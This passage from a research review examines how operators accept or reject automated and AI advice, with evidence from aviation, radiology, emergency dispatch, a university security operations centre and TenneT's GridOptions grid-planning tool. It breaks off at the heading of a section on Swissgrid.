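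Developers can now also have a language model explain every action in ordinary sentences. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using a program that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation to match it. At each hourly step, a language model received the program's previous estimate of demand, the latest reading, the new estimate, the forecast and the chosen action, and had to explain the action in one sentence.

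In the first test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand reading in ten steps, as an attacker might by tampering with a meter. The program's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. Three language models each explained every step, and none of the 30 explanations mentioned that the readings could be wrong. At the last step, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as a routine response to a small rise in demand.

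That explanation was faithful to what the program had calculated, so an operator would find the error very hard to catch. The invented grid display with the outdated limit for line C has the same flaw. Checking the explanation against the program's own data would not reveal the error, because the two agree. The operator would need a separate measurement of demand. Raval and colleagues propose giving the language model such a measurement, but they did not test this.

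The false readings were also fairly subtle, because an error of 600 megawatts did not stand out much from the program's normal error of about 400. The researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected it. If not, the failure is weak evidence about language models in particular.

Another test used steps at which the program had chosen the wrong direction, such as raising generation when demand was about to fall and its own calculations favoured a reduction. The language models justified the wrong action in 80% to 95% of cases, with 20 cases per model. But the instructions encouraged this result. The models were asked why the program had chosen the action, told to concentrate on practical implications and not the mathematics, and given misleading context that implied the action was right. A neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the data,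 might have produced many more objections.

Even without these traps, the explanations scored only between 66% and 78% on the study's measure of quality. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024, so current models may do better. The study shows that an explanation of a grid program can be fluent and wrong, but no operators took part in the tests, so it does not show whether an experienced grid operator would believe such an explanation.

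### Specialists, other participants and the cost of checking

Experiments with specialists support some claims much better than others. Airline pilots change their plans in response to early suggestions, and poor recommendations can make them miss things they would otherwise consider. Licensed nuclear crews benefit from seeing what individual automatic controls are doing. The evidence that more information helps people tell right advice from wrong comes mainly from students and other non-specialists, as does most of the research on confidence figures and enforced delays. These findings may well apply to operators, who know more about what could be wrong but also have more practice at trusting their equipment.

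Only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other, the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text. With transparency, people judged proposals faster in one study and more slowly in another, while a third study found no difference.

In the diversion study, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster on average after the engine failure than those with the plain table. Pilots with continuous support were 99 seconds faster than those with the table, and pilots with both were 119 seconds faster. The differences between these three versions could be due to chance. In the medical emergency, pilots with both forms of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this result is also uncertain (*p* = 0.07).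 In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, the choice of software made no measurable difference to decision time.

Pilots with both forms of support probably decided faster in the medical emergency because they had already done part of the checking. Many had already picked Casablanca for any urgent diversion, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to start checking the same advice when it appeared. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reorient themselves.

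All these figures measure the time and effort of using what is on the screen. They leave out checks that depend on other people or systems, such as running a full grid simulation or finding out where a maintenance crew is. In the Hamburg scenario, the decisive check was a single question asking air traffic control how busy Hanover was. The pilots who chose Hanover had plenty of time to ask, so the time and effort of checking do not explain their mistake. They had not considered that traffic might be a problem, and nothing in the software's recommendation indicated that it might be.

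## Experiments in which operators accept wrong advice

The pilots who chose Hanover made an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information. The US Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made the same kind of error. An error of omission means missing a problem because the software did not report it, as when the crew of the *Royal Majesty* missed their ship's drift.

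Errors of commission and errors of omission both count as automation bias. An operator can avoid an error of commission by checking the recommendation when it arrives, but avoiding an error of omission means continuing to watch the system without being prompted, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

### Following an aid when the gauges are right

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, reports the best-known experiment on both errors. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.

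Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed 6 and gave wrong instructions for 6.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
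| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | no directives |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unreported events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

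Even so, the aid improved performance overall. A student who followed the aid every time and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, so the students' own checking added less than one correct response on average. They responded correctly to 94% of the events with right directives and followed 65% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not nearly as well as a glance at the gauges would have allowed. Many students may have thought that glance wasn't worth the effort, because it took attention away from the moving target and a mistake harmed nobody.

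The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong directives. On average they estimated that it reported about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were 94%. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives followed fewer of the wrong ones, though this may be because people who catch an error remember it.

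### Pilots and a false fire alert

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which professional pilots made similar errors. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

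The pilots' own rule was to look for a second sign of fire, and the other indicators were available. Acting on a doubtful alert can still be sensible, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while a real fire might destroy the aircraft.

False memories may help to explain this gap between what pilots say and what they do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and asked how they had reached their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A pilot who does this sincerely believes they verified the alert, so a questionnaire or interview may record a check that did not happen.

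### How reliable automation draws attention away

In this research, complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain it mainly in terms of attention. Operators with several tasks have to divide their attention among them. If software handles one task reliably, checking that task rarely reveals anything, so they gradually check it less. Each hour without a failure strengthens this habit, which saves effort and does no harm until the software fails.

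The account fits a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People who also had manual tasks missed far more automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures well.

Parasuraman and Manzey think that errors of commission have a similar origin. Some people never look at the evidence that contradicts the advice, and others look at it without taking it in. The second failure is harder to prevent because a record of the person's eye movements or mouse clicks would look the same as a proper check.

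The review concludes that experts are also susceptible to accepting wrong advice, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably solve the problem. Expertise helps people recognise a fault once they are paying attention to it, but does not increase the amount of attention they have. Telling operators to verify everything does not make verification quicker. If software is wrong once in 200 recommendations and each check takes two minutes, an operator who checks them all spends almost seven hours for each error found.

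Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against blaming complacency whenever someone misses an event. They argue that how people use computer help depends on the case, their skills and the design of the tool, and that errors can come from complex decision-making under uncertainty. For example, an operator who assumes nothing has happened when a good rare-event detector gives no alert is reasoning correctly, but will still miss any event the detector fails to report.

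The clearest figures on expertise come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct rating with a right suggestion | Correct rating with a wrong suggestion |
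|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. All the participants had the X-ray in front of them. These figures compare accuracy with right suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones, so part of each drop may be due to the right suggestions helping. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

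### When the software takes over more of the decision

Some researchers describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. The name comes from the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

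In the meta-analysis, a system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation, or did more within a stage. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated this ranking with the ranking of the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the software worked (0.51), but with worse performance once it failed (−0.34) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29).

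The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared software for analysing the situation with software that also selected an action, roughly the step from a diagnosis to a recommendation. The correlation with performance after a failure was about −0.9, but it seems to come from only two of the experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. Two experiments are a weak basis for a rule that software should analyse but never recommend.

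"Failure" in these figures also means that the software stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. Someone whose software stops knows that there is a problem, unlike someone who receives a confident but wrong recommendation. The researchers counted errors of commission and omission as signs of poor situation awareness. The results for situation awareness varied more, with five of 11 experiments finding a loss with more automation, four finding no effect and two finding a gain.

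Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and their performance after a failure did not get worse.

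Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the software kept working and could well help a crew deal with the fault. The awareness measure covered whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. These are good objections, especially the first, but the lumberjack effect still has little support from realistic control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open there.

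### Training, accountability and thinking first

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who flew the same simulator alone or in pairs. Some students were told only that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must verify them. A third group also learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

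Only the lesson about errors clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. The "Verify" prompt made no difference, and neither did the second crew member, perhaps because that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. None of the measures reduced errors of omission.

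Students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The lesson may also have made them reject more of the right ones, but Skitka's analysis did not cover that effect.

Another approach is to let people experience an aid's errors during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants who managed a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid in training were later less complacent and checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, but they were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. This method also requires trainers to know how the aid is likely to fail, and the failures they simulate may be very different from the next real one.

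Making people accountable has had mixed results. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may lead pilots to check, or conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's reminder may add little, and the same is probably true of grid operators and air traffic controllers.

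The most direct way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of this with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. One version asked people for their own answer first, another made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only on request. According to the summary in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026), the designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

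The time this takes is a bigger problem for an operations centre than the poor ratings. A rough plan might be enough, though, since the pilots who sketched their own routes noticed a nearby storm when they had chosen only the next leg.

Making their own judgement first also fails to protect people from errors they share with the software. Hugie and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it erred in the same direction as their own, taking the agreement as confirmation.

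### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) examined the combined effect of good and bad advice in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It mainly tested whether people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. On average, they did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations.

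The team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), used much more data and found similar results. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the people alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular control room. The second comparison also slightly understates the combination's relative performance, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

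An average shortfall could come from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better partner, and better than the people alone when the people were. This hints at rejected good advice, because if the AI is usually right, people can do harm mainly by overruling it. Such overruling is disuse, but it does not mean that the same people would have caught the AI's errors.

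*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Those who had the model may have rejected its good suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement, and work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also learn how to use AI.

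Newer research follows specialists at work, where it is harder to establish which advice was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations. The researchers tested whether doctors who had help from the chatbot wrote noticeably different notes, which would be a sign that they were copying its assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against copying, but doctors who ignored the chatbot completely would produce the same result. The trial also does not show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

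Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an AI system that runs analyses on request, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to assess its work. They had a strong interest in the result and knew the tissue well, which may be why they checked so consistently. But the system's 75 charts and images were all static, and four biologists opened their data in a separate viewer to examine it more closely. One of them got a usable view 24 minutes after a failed first attempt. The study did not measure how many errors the biologists caught. In an earlier study by Mozannar and others, programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions, and sometimes kept checking them after accepting them.

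### How one operator makes both mistakes

A single habit can lead operators both to reject sound advice and to accept unsound advice, though the first error may look like too much suspicion and the second like too much trust. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, has no time to check them, and accepts those that look familiar. If 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones look familiar, the operator rejects 36 good recommendations and accepts 6 bad ones. Investigators would diagnose disuse if they studied only the rejections and automation bias if they studied only the accidents.

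A familiar recommendation is safer if the software is usually right about routine problems and often wrong about unusual ones. But the air traffic controllers in MUFASA favoured their own past solutions, and the pathologists were drawn to estimates that shared their errors. In both cases, the advice felt familiar because it matched the person's own way of thinking, and such a match is no evidence that the advice is right.

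Other cues, such as a good track record, can mislead operators in the same way. A heavy workload can make them accept whatever is quickest, or reject whatever takes longest to carry out, as the controllers in the NASA simulation often did. Fluent language may add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that generative AI makes automation bias more likely because its output sounds more certain than is justified, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

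When advice is hard to check, people have to rely more on such cues, which can lead them to accept or reject it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, the opposite of what this report's title suggests. In field research by Lebovitz and others, however, radiologists in two of three hospital departments did not investigate opaque AI recommendations and left them out of their final decisions. Investigating took considerable effort, the radiologists were already busy, and they could use their own reading of the image instead.

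General warnings about automation bias may therefore just replace one error with the other. If the operator in the example became more suspicious and accepted only 40% of recommendations, right or wrong, they would accept two fewer bad ones but reject 18 more good ones. A quick check that exposed half of the bad recommendations and raised no doubts about the good ones would prevent three of the six bad acceptances without causing the operator to reject any more good recommendations.

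## Decision support in live use: emergency calls, cybersecurity and power grids

In live use, operators deal with real patients, networks and grids, and have months to learn how a tool behaves. For emergency calls, researchers can often also tell which advice was right, because medical records later show what was wrong with the patient.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, their chance of survival falls with every minute without chest compressions. The emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what a bystander says, send help and talk the bystander through compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed the conversation and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed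 a threshold, a prominent alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen.

The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, with nurses and paramedics as dispatchers. Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The software processed 169,049 calls and recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but also raised far more false alarms.

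| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly identified as something else | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The alerts made little difference. In 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts also didn't speed up recognition. Dispatchers took 20 seconds to recognise an arrest after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after it would have appeared in calls where alerts weren't shown.

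These recognition rates are much higher than the overall 77.5% because the comparison covered only arrests that the software had detected, which were apparently easier for dispatchers to recognise too. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so even following every alert could not have produced that gain. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7. The alerts may therefore have helped slightly, but dispatchers still missed 22 cardiac arrests after the software had alerted them.

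Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, suggest that the dispatchers did not trust the software. Most of its alerts were false, and they did not show which part of the conversation had triggered them or how confident the software was. Two of the trial's researchers co-wrote the analysis, so it is well informed, but nobody measured the dispatchers' reasons.

The dispatchers could also check an alert quickly. According to Amann and colleagues, the protocol was to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. But the second answer may be as misleading as the first. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later study of the cardiac arrests that the software missed. Callers had often described the symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or struggled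 with the language.

Ignoring the alerts was probably a mistake overall. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Unless ambulances are very scarce, this seems worthwhile, because people are unlikely to survive a cardiac arrest after 15 minutes without chest compressions. The false alarms were also less disruptive than they might seem, because dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to about two-thirds of those calls anyway.

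Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that developers should reduce the false alarms. The trial cannot show whether either would have worked. It may also understate the alerts' effect, because every dispatcher saw alerts on some calls and could have learned from those alerts how to recognise a cardiac arrest on calls without them.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

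Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two of the 18 they found were randomised trials, the one in Copenhagen and a Swedish one with a more encouraging result.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial, which covered situations where one ambulance became free while several non-urgent patients were waiting for one. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated as most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

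Dispatchers chose the same patient as the software in 80.9% of cases when they could see its choice, compared with 54.0% when they could not. The researchers judged the decisions by the patients' vital signs, which ambulance or hospital staff measured later. The ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3% of cases with the software's help and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have sent it to that patient in 55.7% of cases.

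This improvement only just reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random estimate of the missing vital signs could remove it. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned number of cases. Some dispatchers may have repeated the request when the software did not show its choice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

The increase from 54.0% to 80.9% is still too large for these problems to account for. The dispatchers could click for more information about the risk assessment, but they had no quick way to confirm over the phone which patient was sicker. They mostly followed the advice even so. One likely reason is that they had asked for it, whereas the Copenhagen alerts appeared in the middle of a conversation. Following it also required no extra ambulance, since the available one was going to one of the patients either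 way. The dispatchers had little reason to prefer their own judgement, which was only slightly better than chance.

The dispatchers were less good at deciding when to follow the software. Its choice was right in 78.5% of cases when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was not, but dispatchers followed it about equally often, in 81.7% and 80.3% of cases. Had they always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, so by this measure their overrides lowered accuracy overall. Some overrides may have reflected things the dispatchers knew that vital signs do not capture.

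The software may also have shortened the discussion. After the dispatcher pressed the button, the typical wait before an ambulance set off for the chosen patient was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

### Screenshots in a security operations centre

A security analyst has more ways to check advice than a dispatcher on the phone, but checking takes longer. Suppose an alert shows that a computer on a university network has contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device was using that internal address at the time, and identifies the device's owner. Most of this work is copying values from one program into another. The analyst spends only a small part of the time deciding whether the alert matters, and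 usually decides that it does not.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month study at a large university's security operations centre, where two doctoral students from the research team worked as analysts. The team built an assistant called the Companion to do the lookups. Its language model runs on a computer inside the centre, so sensitive data stays on the network. An analyst enters the number of a ticket, the record of an alert and what analysts did about it. The Companion then queries the relevant systems, using each result to decide what to look up next, and drafts a report with its evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. It can read data but cannot change anything. The analyst edits or replaces the draft and files the final report under their own name.

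In late April 2026 the researchers began offering the Companion to other analysts. Its first drafts gave the results of each lookup as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The analysts had reason to be careful, because a language model can invent a result that looks exactly like a real one, but an analyst who repeats every lookup saves no time.

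Analysts always included screenshots of the original sources in their own reports, so the researchers made the Companion do the same. With each lookup, its software also opened the corresponding web page and took a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have faked the image, and an analyst could see at a glance that a reputation service really had flagged an address.

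In the four weeks before this change, analysts had used the Companion on three tickets. In the nine weeks after it, they used it on 105 and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of the final reports. In the last four weeks of measurement, they used it on 47.9% of the centre's tickets.

This is the best evidence from live use that specialists reject correct information when they cannot check it, and use it once checking becomes easy. But the baseline was only three tickets, and other things changed too. Analysts were getting used to the tool, and the researchers were on hand to help and introduced a new report layout in mid-July.

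The screenshots also saved analysts work unrelated to verification. The centre's reports normally included screenshots, so without them even an analyst who fully trusted the text would have had to open each page and capture it. To separate the two effects, researchers could show analysts the source pages but have them take the report's screenshots themselves. If use still rose, easier checking would be the likely reason.

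### Keeping the evidence and deleting the action

Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's draft with the analyst's final report for all 108 tickets. Analysts kept at least part of the text in 98 reports (91%) and the verdict in 72 (67%). They kept the recommended action in 74 (69%), and in the other 34 they deleted it and recommended doing nothing.

| Companion's verdict | Drafts | Analyst deleted the action |
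|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

The 69% figure overstates agreement, because drafts with a "harmless" verdict recommended no action that an analyst could delete. Analysts deleted the recommended action in almost half of the other 70 drafts.

In these cases, the analysts seemed to accept the Companion's evidence but disagree about what to do, often because they had information that it lacked. The final report was typically 94.2% similar to the draft when analysts deleted the action and 97.2% similar when they kept it. Of the 40 drafts with an "uncertain" verdict, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these concerned traffic to the same service, which makes a device inside the network reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but so do students who run their own devices. Analysts at a university know that this is ordinary,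 but that knowledge was not in any system the Companion could query.

In seven cases the Companion's verdict was "malicious" but the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Most of these disagreements were matters of judgement. In four, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no need to treat it as an attack.

One of the seven was a clear error by the Companion. A campus computer had contacted a harmless service that tells users their internet address. Some malware uses the same service, so the alert linked to an example of such malware as background. The Companion reported this malware as if it were on the computer, and looked it up in a public malware database. A screenshot of that lookup would be genuine and would show real malware, but would not support the verdict. Screenshots prove where evidence came from, but analysts still have to judge whether it concerns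 the computer in question and supports the verdict.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts changed many verdicts, and one caught an invented web address by asking the Companion where it had come from. But on 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent no message after their first request, and they filed 35 drafts essentially word for word. They may have read these drafts carefully and found nothing wrong, or barely read them.

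The records are not enough to settle this, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. Analysts never added an action or made one stronger. Since most alerts are harmless, an analyst who deleted actions without much thought would usually be right. If one of the 34 deleted actions was a response to a real intrusion, the analyst's report would still say no action was necessary.

Analysts could also edit the instructions that told the Companion how to investigate and lay out its report. When they used their own instructions, the typical similarity between draft and final report was 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original instructions. The researchers' mid-July version, which changed only the layout, reached 94.2%. Some of this increase is automatic, because an analyst who has already specified the layout has less to rearrange. The increase is evidence that the drafts became more convenient,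 but not that they became more accurate.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three analysts who used the Companion most saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate is rough because it relies on the analysts' own guesses about how long they took without the tool. One analyst estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with the Companion. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so those tickets may have differed from the rest.

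The three analysts accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets, so the results largely reflect their habits. Most analysts at the centre were students working part-time, though managers limited the Companion to those with at least six months' experience. The tool was also unofficial and analysts used it at their own risk, so they might check less carefully if their managers had approved it. Towards the end, one analyst said they no longer worked on tickets without it. This suggests the tool was useful, but it is a possible problem at a centre that also exists to train students, who may get less practice at investigating alerts themselves.

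### GridOptions at TenneT

A grid operator's best evidence of the effect of a switching plan is a simulation, and TenneT's GridOptions tool provides simulations of several plans at once. The first version covers a part of the Dutch grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Cheap land there has attracted many solar parks, and power now flows in ways that operators are not used to.

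Operators can split a substation by opening a coupler, a switch that connects two parts of it. Viebahn and colleagues describe how the tool turns these options into plans for the next day:

1. It uses a fast, approximate method to calculate the load on the lines for every layout it considers. It does this for each period of the day, with the grid intact and after the failure of any one element.
2. It discards layouts that would cause an overload and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
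3. It combines the remaining layouts into plans for the whole day. It looks for low loads on the intact grid and after a failure, as well as few switching times, few open couplers and few changes from one layout to the next. These aims conflict, so it repeats the search with many different weightings.
4. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 that use different substations or are best at different things.
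5. It runs these plans through the detailed simulator that TenneT already uses for its operations.

The operator first sees the default plan, in which all couplers stay closed. If this would overload a line, the operator can add other plans to the table and compare their highest load in each period, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. For a promising plan, they can open the detailed results for each possible failure and a drawing of the switches. The display also marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely, so the operator would see when a plan needs a crew on site.

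Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%, and that the tool's plans were significantly better than the ones operators often consider. These calculations show that good plans exist, but they do not measure how much congestion operators have avoided by using them.

When TenneT first deployed the tool, it gave operators a short, fixed list of plans, and each day the tool recalculated how those plans would perform under the latest forecast. TenneT decided against providing a new set every day because calculating one took too long and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The developers intended to update the list about once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators.

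This arrangement lets operators do much of the verification in advance. If an operator needs an hour to understand a plan and then considers it on 20 days, that averages three minutes a day. The operator still has to check each day's loads and anything the forecast leaves out, such as a new fault. However, the list may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

In their 2025 evaluation, Viebahn and colleagues tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI decision support was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

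Three of the operators then did freer tasks and rated usability at 92 out of 100 and workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three for their especially good performance in the earlier tasks. The workload rating of zero suggests that the tasks were much easier than a difficult day in the control room. The operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew what the plan involved, as one would hope with a fixed list.

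Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks included a poor plan. The evaluation therefore shows that operators can navigate the tool, but not that showing several options helps them reject bad advice. Several of the researchers worked for TenneT, which developed the tool.

### A planned tool that operators can steer

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) criticise GridOptions for offering only one-way assistance. Operators can sort, filter and inspect its plans, but they cannot tell it to keep one part of a plan and look for a better version of the rest. Two of these critics, Koster and Viebahn, work at TenneT, and Viebahn also led the work on GridOptions.

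Koster and colleagues asked operators to think aloud in TenneT's control room. They found that decisions depend heavily on how much time is left and how uncertain the forecast is. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but the forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. Close to real time, they know where the problem is but have little time to solve it. The planned tool therefore works differently at each stage:

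- The day before, the operator compares several forecasts and asks the software whether a plan made for one would also work under another.
- During the day, the operator builds a plan in steps. If the best plans all use the same layout at one substation, the operator can fix that layout and ask for the best option at a second substation. The software then keeps testing the plan against new forecasts and warns the operator if it is no longer good enough.
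- After an unexpected failure, the operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes, then chooses a plan from the results.

A plan built in steps should be easier to verify, because operators see the effect of one change before adding another. Working in steps also lets them use what they know, as Gardner and colleagues' prototype does.

The extra control takes time, and Koster and colleagues note that the tool could produce many results for operators to track. Operators could also steer the software towards the answer they already wanted, as some pilots did in the diversion study. Koster and colleagues have designed screens for the new tool but have not tested them with operators.

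### Automatic activation at Swissgrid

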